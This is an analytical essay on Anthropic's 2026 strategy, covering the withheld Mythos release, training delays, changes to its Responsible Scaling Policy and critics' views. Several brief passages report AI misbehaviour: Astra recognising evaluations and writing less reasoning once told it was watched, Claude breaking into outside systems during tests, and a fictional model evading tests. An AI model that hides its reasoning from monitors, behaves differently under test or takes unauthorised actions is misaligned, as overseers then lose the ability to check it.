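A lab can also build frontier models and delay selling them. According to Amodei, Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. In April it announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. Goldstein writes that the model could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in networks that people had believed to be highly secure. Anthropic gave a limited set of partners access for defensive work. It made models of this class generally available in June, after strengthening its safeguards against hacking.

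Amodei writes that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that Anthropic probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In return, he says, many companies secured their systems before models with these abilities became widely available. Zvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot by making the choices on Amodei's list, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

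Rivals kept developing their own models during the delay. OpenAI shifted its staff and chips towards coding in March and released GPT-5.5 in April. The delay applied to only one class of Anthropic's products, and the company kept selling its other models throughout.

The delay did get attention from governments. A supporter of a unilateral pause points to Claudia Plattner, the president of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, who responded to Mythos by calling for a German AI safety institute. The same writer thinks that withholding the model alarmed people more than its hacking abilities did. Others replied that politicians would have dismissed the decision alone as hype, and that warnings from banks with large security budgets had more influence. A lab that trailed the frontier could not have sent this signal, because another company would have had the dangerous model first. This is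 the best evidence for Amodei's view that a lab's position in the race matters.

Critics question how careful the restriction was. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it. One forum commenter objected that the company considered Mythos too dangerous for the public yet trusted it to an arbitrary set of firms that were also among its biggest potential customers. Giving only large firms access is defensible when the purpose is to repair widely used software, but it also meant that Anthropic lost less business than if it had withheld the model entirely.

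"Lead" is also too vague a word for what Anthropic gave up, since a company can be ahead in what it sells or in what it has built. By holding back Mythos, Anthropic went four months without selling its best model, but this didn't speed up rivals' training. It may even have slowed them, since they could neither distil Mythos nor study it as a product. Anthropic could still use the unreleased model in its own research. If METR is right that most of Anthropic's recent speed-up comes from its own AI, then delaying a release relieves the pressure rivals feel from losing customers without slowing Anthropic's research.

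### The delays of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI reports that he wanted the time to strengthen security and improve alignment, that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the progress by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leads between American companies are so short. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

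The other measure is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment.

The wait delays a company very little. If a new model made research 20 percent faster, 14 days on the old model would put the company behind by 2.8 days of work at the old speed, which it would make up in about 2.3 days at the new speed. Even if the new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be a week. The measure is useful because it tests whether a company can separate safety work from capabilities work at all, and because it gives researchers a short time to examine a new model before it helps to build its successor.

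Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm either measure. The blog Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. Anthropic also decides which research is exempt and which is forbidden during the 14 days. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge that distinction, but according to the blog he doesn't say that anyone checks the wait or publishes a record of which projects used the new model.

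There is some indirect evidence for the longer delay. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on October 26, stated that the company had recently put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft. The blog's writer, though hostile, reasons that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk and so believes that Anthropic did delay something. The same writer complains more sharply that Anthropic first described the delay to investors as a business risk, then five weeks later to the public as leadership on safety. Both descriptions can be accurate, and a delay disclosed to investors is more believable than one announced in an essay. But rivals could have learned little from the essay that they could not already have read in October.

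They did not slow down in response. Google released two models, Hydrogen and Neon, in mid-November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. These companies had presumably finished most of the work before October 26, so the releases show only that neither held back a finished product. On November 30, OpenAI published a statement by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, asking every frontier lab to promise never to build a superintelligence it could not control. Tech Trenches notes that the statement had no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. Anthropic also kept its products on schedule. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, though it was holding back some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improved.

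Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the essay, but the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy. If investors do tolerate a six-week delay, that helps the race to the top, because other companies can see that investors will accept restraint, but it also makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice.

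OpenAI had set a similar example three months earlier, in August, when it held back work on its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of OpenAI's and Anthropic's usual roles. A few days before, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. By early September Anthropic had paused some training too, and Fortune (2026) described the two companies as competing to show which was more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

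That looks like a race to the top with OpenAI in front. Anthropic's own incidents and the attack on Hugging Face gave both companies reasons to stop other than imitation, so Anthropic may not have been following OpenAI when it paused. Still, the episode weakens the argument that good examples have to come from a lab that calls itself safety-focused.

### Leading outright

A lab that tries to lead gets the most attention from governments and recruits, and it pushes its rivals hardest. It also has to keep paying for its position. In The Week's press round-up *Anthropic*, Jasmine Sun of the New York Times writes that Anthropic will use the money from its stock-market listing to buy "more compute to reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals do". The listing raised $81 billion, about 11 times what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. This is Sun's own account of the purpose, and it contradicts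 Amodei's statement that the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI first. In the same round-up, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg worries about the new shareholders, recalling that after Facebook's listing in 2012, Mark Zuckerberg kept invoking the company's mission while it looked for harmful new ways to keep people scrolling.

A lead in AI lasts less time than it used to. OpenAI's GPT-4 went about a year without a close rival, from March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3. In 2026 OpenAI released a competing model within minutes of Anthropic's in February, within a week in April and within ten days in November. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Claude Fable 5.2 by November 19, ten days after Anthropic released Fable, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many tests. On a separate index by the firm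 Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's model was three points behind.

A company can be further ahead in private than the scores of its public models suggest. Anthropic had Mythos for four months before ordinary customers could buy anything like it, and OpenAI also has models that it hasn't released. So the November tie shows that customers could choose between two about equally capable models, but not whether one company was a month or two ahead in private.

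Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to delaying a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. If rivals usually catch up within weeks, that condition may rarely hold when a delay is needed.

### Spending the lead on safety

Influencing rivals may not require being in first place, but another part of the case for Anthropic does. Plan C, which Alexander defends in *Against SURA*, works only if the careful companies have a lead they can use for alignment research before their rivals catch up. People who discuss the plan call this "burning the lead."

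How long careful companies can pause depends on their lead over the nearest company that won't join them. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI is one month ahead of a third developer that refuses to pause. If Anthropic pauses alone, it has one month before OpenAI catches up. If OpenAI pauses too, Anthropic has two months before the third developer catches up. In this example, a safety lab gains as much time by persuading its closest rival to pause as by doubling its own lead, and it can do so without racing harder.

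Alexander wants to save the lead for the last moment because researchers could then study models on the brink of superintelligence and get help from them. He calls the plan dangerous and says the companies would have to get many subtle points right, but he finds it hard to think of a better one if a global pause fails.

A careful company may get less safety research done if it waits to use its lead. Suppose a rival is four months of work behind today. If AI later doubles the speed of everyone's research, the rival will need only two months to catch up. The company's safety researchers will also work twice as fast, so they will get four months' worth of work done in that time, the same as if the company had stopped today. Waiting then helps only because the later models are more informative to study. The company will get less done by waiting if AI speeds up safety research less than capabilities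 research, which is plausible because METR measured the doubling on well-specified tasks and much of alignment research is hard to specify.

Earlier delays also use up the lead that the plan requires. By Amodei's account, Anthropic lost a good part of one lead by withholding Mythos and may lose six weeks of another through the delay in pretraining. A company that wanted to reach the end with as much lead time as possible would have done neither. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 therefore only partly fits the plan, unless it expects to rebuild the lead each time.

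In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, published on November 29, the day before Amodei's essay, CA23 nevertheless takes a version of this plan to be the company's real strategy. In this version, Anthropic also lets AI systems rapidly improve themselves and gambles on a "pivotal act", a single decisive action that removes the danger from everyone else's AI.

CA23 rejects the strategy but makes several points in its favour. Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to reach, and this is one of the very few fully developed plans for reaching it. Anthropic's models are less prone than OpenAI's to everyday misalignment, meaning misbehaviour that users can already see. People today are not very moral, which might be a reason for Anthropic to want power for itself. And if the risk of misalignment is negligible, the strategy might be the best available. This last point is a weak defence of using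 up a lead to work on safety, because a company facing a negligible risk of misalignment would have little reason to stop and study it. CA23 also credits Anthropic with influence on policy and on its competitors' safety practices, but the history of the RSP suggests that a company could have much of that influence from second place.

CA23's main practical objection is that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month. That is a short time to find a flaw in a new kind of system, try a remedy, retrain the model and check that the remedy worked. In a LessWrong story about a company in this position, 40 percent of the staff are working on the problem three weeks into the pause. They have tried several new sets of training data, but the results are inconclusive because the model may have detected the tests. One month of lead remains, and everyone is eager to patch up one of the doubtful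 versions and release it.

The story is fiction, but the difficulty with testing is real. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes what happened when OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and test Astra. Around half the time, the model could tell that researchers were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A pause of a few weeks can therefore leave a company no surer that its model is safe, with its rivals closer behind. Rodriguez adds that each week of delay lets competitors win over customers, investors and researchers, so the pressure to stop testing grows as the lead shrinks.

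Paul Christiano argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters most. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he speaks for himself and not for OpenAI. His argument is hard to reconcile with saving the whole lead for the end, because a company that has never practised stopping may find in its last month that its controls don't work. On this view, the six-week delay and the 14-day wait are useful as rehearsals even if they add little safety themselves.

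The only long lead that Anthropic claims is a national one. In a paper on competition with China, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop Chinese developers from evading export controls and distilling American models. That would be enough time for serious safety work, but no single company owns the lead. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI or Google would take first place, so the American developers would have to stop together to use the lead for safety.

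## How Anthropic's limits on its own competition changed

If American developers can use a lead for safety only by stopping together, a promise by one of them to stop alone looks pointless. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and withdrew it in February 2026. Several people who dealt with the company in its early years also believed that it would never release a model better than its rivals' best, and it no longer behaves that way. Anthropic has argued throughout, with little change, that careful people have to work with the most advanced models to make AI safer, but it has drawn increasingly permissive conclusions from that argument.

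### From doubt to a place near the frontier

Amodei joined the field in 2014, hoping that AI would speed up medical research. In his November essay, he recalls that the dangers soon made him face the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He concluded that careful builders could lower the danger.

The doubt did not keep him from capabilities research. A critical forum post, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, points out that he co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, also did much of that work. OpenAI's policy team, led by another future co-founder, Jack Clark, did restrict releases. In February 2019 the company withheld the full GPT-2 as too dangerous, then published it in stages over the rest of the year. Anthropic likewise trained Claude in 2022 and held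 it back. From the beginning, these researchers were more willing to delay a model's release than to not build it.

Anthropic gave its reasons in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). Some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic added that buying access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need their own model to look inside it or retrain it.

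In the same essay, Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities, and it had begun to offer Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The company recognised that its safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that excessive caution might leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It called this a balancing act and set no rule for how close to the frontier was close enough.

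Andy Matuschak, a researcher who designs software for learning, found the essay unpersuasive because it hardly discussed incentives. He argued in his notes that the founders, funders, employees and the company itself would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim to resist this pressure needed a long justification. Events since then have mostly supported him.

### The promise people remember

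Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented its largest version as better than competing models. The effect on rivals is uncertain, but the move surprised people who thought Anthropic had ruled out such a release.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, wrote in a post that is no longer online that he had understood the company to have a policy of not advancing the frontier. A pseudonymous writer on AI remembered a more detailed plan from a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but it would sell only second-best models and wait for someone else to raise the standard. This would let it keep up without adding to the race. A critic of the company later reported that another early investor, a former executive of the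 cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression, and that Anthropic's leaders had said similar things to prospective employees.

Nobody has produced a written promise by Anthropic to keep Claude behind its rivals. *Core views* expresses only a wish not to speed up progress. In an early interview Amodei said that the company should not be "racing ahead" or building much bigger models than other organisations, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In 2023 he said that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration around ChatGPT's release. These remarks describe an attitude and a past choice, though a listener could easily take them for a policy.

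One Anthropic employee, who had tried to understand the strategy before joining, denied ever having this impression. The employee had understood that the company was thinking carefully about each release and advancing capabilities where safety research required it. In the employee's view, the RSP then made the strategy more definite, because Anthropic would build and release whatever its safety commitments allowed. Other employees told a critic that avoiding advances was never an explicit commitment, though it might have been a working priority a couple of years earlier. If so, Anthropic may have held back for a time and then stopped.

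A leaked investor presentation makes the promise harder to believe. In it, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The writer who had spoken to Amodei thought both accounts could be true, because a company can be far ahead in the lab and still sell only its second-best model. A newcomer would hesitate to spend billions on competing if Anthropic could release something better at any time. Others doubted that investors would put billions into a company that held back its best model.

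Claude 3 may not have broken the promise. One defender pointed out that, apart from a test of graduate-level science questions, it scored little better than the original GPT-4, which was then a year old, and worse than a version OpenAI released in November 2023. If so, Anthropic's publicity exaggerated how good the model was. This defence does not work for more recent models. Amodei now writes of giving up parts of a commercial lead, which Anthropic could not have if it were still selling second-best models.

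Amodei most likely described an intention that his listeners took as a commitment. Several people came away with much the same belief, so it is unlikely that just one of them misunderstood him, though some described their memories only after others had. Anthropic benefited from the belief while it lasted, because worried engineers and donors would rather support a company that stays out of the race. It did not announce that the intention had changed. Amodei's race to the top depends on recruits rewarding companies for good practices, but some recruits may have rewarded Anthropic for a practice that it had never formally adopted and that its rivals could not copy.

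By 2026 Anthropic was openly competing for first place. In September Amodei described a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly fast, in which the company would show that it could be careful and succeed commercially. That month Karpf noted that Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 7 in protest at the race.

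### From pausing alone to pausing when ahead

The promise in the RSP was firmer because Anthropic published it. The first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The pause did not depend on what other developers did. Version 2, in October 2024, kept the commitment but allowed more judgement in applying it. Anthropic would make a general case that a model was still far from a dangerous threshold instead of running tests specified in advance, and it could go six months between full assessments instead of three.

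Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding standards are now mostly recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them alone. For itself, it sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but it describes these goals as "not hard commitments". It also promises a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing.

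An appendix about competitors still contains some promises to delay. They concern what Anthropic calls highly capable models, which it defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
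| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

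The last row is not in the appendix. It describes the case that the other promises leave out, which may be the most likely one because the leading American developers are so close together. A pause would also set Anthropic back the most in that case. The promise about better safeguards is the closest the policy comes to a race to the top with Anthropic as the follower, but it covers only measures that would burden Anthropic no more than they burden the rival. Anthropic kept the appendix when it issued version 3.4 in July.

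The company attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*.

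Anthropic could have reasoned this way in 2023, when it already had competitors and was behind the strongest of them. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company explains the change partly by the effect of its first RSP, which it had expected to encourage others to adopt similar policies. The company now suggests that this has not happened as it hoped. It also mentions a political climate hostile to regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish their own frameworks, which Anthropic still counts as a success, but it evidently did not trust them to stop when Anthropic itself would.

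Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the companies could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law but instead spent years stalling regulation. He has a point about Anthropic, whose amendments weakened SB 1047, although it later endorsed SB 53.

### How a limit turns into a safety cost

Suppose a company believes that its lead makes the world safer because it is more careful than whoever would otherwise lead. To that company, a rule that slows it down makes its own models safer but helps more dangerous rivals catch up. It keeps the rule as long as the rule never slows it down. Once the rule would cause real delay, the company starts to see it as a danger, especially in a close race. Critics therefore expect such limits to be removed at about the time they would begin to matter, and the people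 who remove them can sincerely describe this as a gain for safety.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that "the race made the brake a liability". The writer finds Kaplan's logic sound and is worried because he thinks nobody had to lie. He notes that investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the promise, $183 billion in September 2025, when the promise still stood, and $380 billion in the month the company dropped it. He admits that these dates cannot show a motive. They also cannot show that the rising valuation caused the change, because Anthropic's models were becoming more capable over the same period, and more capable models come closer to a safety threshold whatever the company is worth.

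The illustrative numbers from the break-even calculation show how the reasoning works. The careful lab has a one-third chance of arriving first, with a risk of 0.12 if it does, and its rivals have a risk of 0.19, so the total is 0.167. Now imagine a strict rule that would cut the lab's own risk to 0.10 but slow it so much that its chance of arriving first fell to one-sixth. The total would be

⅙ × 0.10 + ⅚ × 0.19 = 0.175.

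The lab would conclude that its safety rule made the world more dangerous, and drop it. If the same rule caused no delay, the total would fall to 0.160, and the lab would keep it.

But this result depends on the lab's estimate of its own risk. Suppose its risk is really 0.18 and the rule would cut it to 0.16. The same slowdown would then lower the total slightly, from 0.187 to 0.185. A company that overrates its own care will drop rules it should keep, and it has few ways to discover the mistake, because nobody can measure these risks.

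The calculation also includes the lead the lab loses but not the pressure it takes off its rivals. At the rough rate from Gan's model, each month of delay for the whole field removes about 6 percent of the risk. In the first example, the strict rule would be worth keeping if it delayed the whole field by a little less than a month. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, so by his own account a fair calculation has to include the reduced pressure on rivals.

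Nolan reports that after Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

### Does stopping alone protect nobody?

Anthropic's defence is strongest if the first very powerful system decides everything and several rivals are close behind. A lab that stopped for good would then change little except who built that system first. But restraint by one company can still help, as it does in Gan's model, where the other labs respond by slowing down too.

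The defence is weaker for dangers that come from Anthropic's own models. If someone stole Claude, or Anthropic lost control of it, a pause at Anthropic could have prevented the harm whatever OpenAI was doing. Models that Anthropic was testing have already taken unauthorised actions in the real world. The first RSP addressed the dangers from Anthropic's own models. Version 3 puts more weight on the risk to the world as a whole, so the danger from other companies' models can count as a reason for Anthropic to continue developing its own.

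Anthropic added some protection against abuse of this argument. If it relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the danger that others already create, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must then all give their approval. In April Anthropic also let the Trust request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These rules are a useful check on the company's reasoning, but they don't require it to stop if the reasoning turns out badly.

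Chris Painter, the director of METR, welcomed the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Without a fixed line, a company can justify each small increase in danger by comparing it with the previous one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one of Anthropic's board members defended the more flexible approach as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, however, Odysseus has himself tied to the mast because he knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer towards them, and that his reasons will seem good to him at the time.

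Anthropic removed its promise to pause before it had to keep it. It writes that no developer had yet been left pausing while others raced ahead, but that this "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". Removing the promise early was more honest than waiting for the threshold and then breaking it. But a promise to accept a competitive disadvantage is useful only if the company keeps it when the disadvantage arrives, and Anthropic withdrew this one when it saw the disadvantage coming.

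### Limits that held

The same week, Anthropic refused to give up a different limit. On the day Anthropic published version 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to relax the company's restrictions on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. Duffy and Eadicicco reported that Anthropic would not accept AI-controlled weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department then cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide models for classified networks.

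Anthropic's refusal to sign the military contract is the best counterexample to the claim that it drops any limit that starts to hurt the company. Refusing did not keep AI out of the military, because a competitor took over the work at once, as the replacement argument predicts. If Anthropic had reasoned about weapons as it did about pausing, it could have signed on the grounds that a careful supplier was better than a careless one. But the refusal cost Anthropic money without slowing its research. The contract was small beside its revenue, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. So a company can keep a limit like this one even if it believes that its lead protects the world.

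A limit in the RSP also held in May 2025. Anthropic's tests suggested that Claude Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons, so the company applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. But it had the safeguards ready in time to release the model, so it never had to choose between stopping and breaking its promise. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* describes this, though it mainly accuses the company of dropping another part of the policy. Version 3 promises to keep protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 safeguards.

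The limits of late 2026 are harder for the critics to explain, because the postponed pretraining and the 14-day wait slow Anthropic's own work. The company also moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. On November 30, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company was also pausing the general release of new advanced models. Counting the delay to Mythos, Anthropic has held itself back more since it gave up the binding promise than it is known to have done while the promise was in force. The mechanism explains why the company removes fixed rules, but it does not imply that the company will never choose to slow down.

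Both who decides and what would force a stop have changed. Under the first RSP, Anthropic had to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards, so uncertainty counted against continuing. Amodei now writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, which is much harder to establish than a lack of safeguards. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote after Coxon's resignation that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Such a company might have to stop under a rule like the first, but it could continue under Amodei's condition, because not having a plan doesn't prove that no plan could work.

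The November measures are also much weaker than what Amodei wants the law to require. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a model can take part in building its own successor without human involvement, while Anthropic has imposed a wait of 14 days on itself. Critics can say that the company chose a delay too short to hurt it. Anthropic can answer that a long wait makes sense only if its rivals have to wait too, and that none of them had promised even 14 days.

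## Telling a reason from a rationalization

Each time Anthropic loosened a limit on itself, it gave a reason, and each reason also let it keep competing. A critic can call this rationalization, and the charge is often plausible. But neither convenience nor sincerity determines whether an argument is true, so Amodei's motive to believe his argument isn't enough to show that he is wrong.

### What the charge can prove

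A vaccine may work even though the company that makes it profits from saying so. Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. But the profit motive matters to someone who has only the company's word, because the company might have said the same about a vaccine that did nothing.

A made-up example shows how much a motive matters. Suppose a reader thinks a safety lab is equally likely to lower or raise the total risk. If the lab lowers it, its chief executive will say so 95 percent of the time. If the lab raises it, he will still say that it lowers risk 80 percent of the time, because he has a company to run and believes in it. Hearing him say so should raise the reader's confidence that the lab lowers risk from 50 percent to about 54 percent. If he had nothing to gain and would make that mistake only 20 percent of the time, the same words should raise it to about 83 percent.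 So a motive can remove most of the value of his testimony, but pushing the reader far below 50 percent would take evidence against the claim itself.

The same applies to the break-even calculation, which needs an estimate of how careful the lab is. For Anthropic, the main source of that information is Anthropic itself. In the favourable case, raising only the lab's own risk from 0.12 to 0.18 cuts the break-even acceleration from 20 percent to about 7 percent. A reader who suspects motivated reasoning can redo the calculation with less flattering numbers.

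A sincere person can still rationalize. Karpf thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but compares him to the effective altruists, who by Karpf's account set out to find the best ways of doing good and ended up buying themselves a castle. Even honest people with a stake in a question tend to err in their own favour, rather than in every direction as they would if they were merely confused.

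Four questions help separate reasons from rationalizations without guessing at Amodei's motives. Has the lab said when, by its own argument, it should stop? Does it accept losses when safety and commerce conflict? Would it accept the same argument from a rival? Has it made predictions that could have turned out wrong?

### A condition for stopping

In his November essay, Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, which makes it stronger than it looks. But he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind or who would decide. He writes that good choices can make the risks "very small" but gives no number, so two people at Anthropic could look at the same alarming test result and disagree about whether to stop. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would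 notice that AI could no longer be built safely, or why he would then stop.

The condition also leaves out the most likely way for the race-to-the-top argument to fail, which is that rivals copy little from Anthropic but speed up a lot because of its presence. This could happen even if safe AI is possible. The argument would then imply that Anthropic should stop competing at the frontier, but Amodei's condition would allow it to continue. Anthropic does not seem to have published a criterion for that case.

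Anthropic has published conditions for slowing down, though most of them depend on other companies. Under its current safety policy, it promises to delay mainly when it has a significant lead. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company's June 2026 call for a pause required well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and have a way to check on one another. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls that "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The November delay in training doesn't depend on rivals, but Amodei hasn't said how much progress on safety and security would satisfy him.

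A useful criterion could be simple. For example, Anthropic could promise to stop releasing models ahead of its rivals if outside evaluators found twice in a row that its safeguards were no better than theirs. The company might reasonably fear that a crude threshold would force it to stop for a bad reason, and Amodei cites the need for flexibility in defending the looser safety policy. But when a company keeps that much flexibility, outsiders can't tell whether its condition for stopping has been met, and this is the weakest part of Anthropic's record.

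### The losses Anthropic has accepted

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, asked publicly what kind of company Anthropic really was. He listed nine things it had done in the past year that sped up AI or weakened restraint. In a long reply, Amodei thanked him for the criticism and agreed that some of the nine were mistakes. Zvi reprints the reply and summarises both lists.

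| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Setting up a team to design its own chips | Ordinary business that began before his September call for pacing |
| Signing computing deals worth $500 billion | The same |
| Having Claude "lead" 26 percent of its AI development tasks | The same |
| Spending heavily on computing to speed up its own AI research | The same |
| Dropping its commitment to pause alone | Necessary for flexibility |
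| Writing a separate, weaker safety framework to comply with California law | Necessary for flexibility |
| Telling Congress that Claude's hacking incidents did not show misaligned goals | Could have been handled better |
| Saying that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better |
| Circulating a draft federal bill that would override state laws | Could have been handled better |

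The first four answers may be accurate, but they don't help Amodei much. For the race-to-the-top argument to work, a careful company's influence has to outweigh the speed it adds, and a frontier lab adds speed mostly through ordinary business. The company did not breach its call for slowness by acting before it made the call, but computing deals on that scale will presumably supply chips for years afterward.

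The letter to Congress matters more than its place on the list suggests. Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, and Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this explanation. Amodei's theory relies on the company giving the public honest analyses of risk, but its first analysis here favoured the explanation that made its product look better. We would expect this kind of error if the company were rationalizing, although it did correct it.

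#### One proposal on both lists

Amodei's reply included his own list of choices that were good for safety but bad for Anthropic. One was his call in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and he says people attacked the company intensely for it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he also wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

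The draft bill on Calvin's list came from the same proposal, according to an Anthropic spokesperson. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and only the Commerce Department could act. So although Amodei counted asking for this power as a sacrifice, the government could seldom have used it under the terms Anthropic drafted.

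Experts disagreed about how bad this was. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, an existing bill in Congress, and arguably worse than current law for stopping a dangerous release. Charlie Bullock thought it "pretty reasonable", and better than the FRONTIER Act on outside auditors, though weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He offered an innocent reason for keeping the shutdown power weak: a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse it.

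Anthropic had reason to fear this after its dispute with the Defense Department. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that the company feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. He and Bullock describe much the same fear. Acting on it protects Anthropic, but it is also a sensible worry about presidential power, so we can't tell from the text whether the company wrote the draft out of self-interest or out of that worry.

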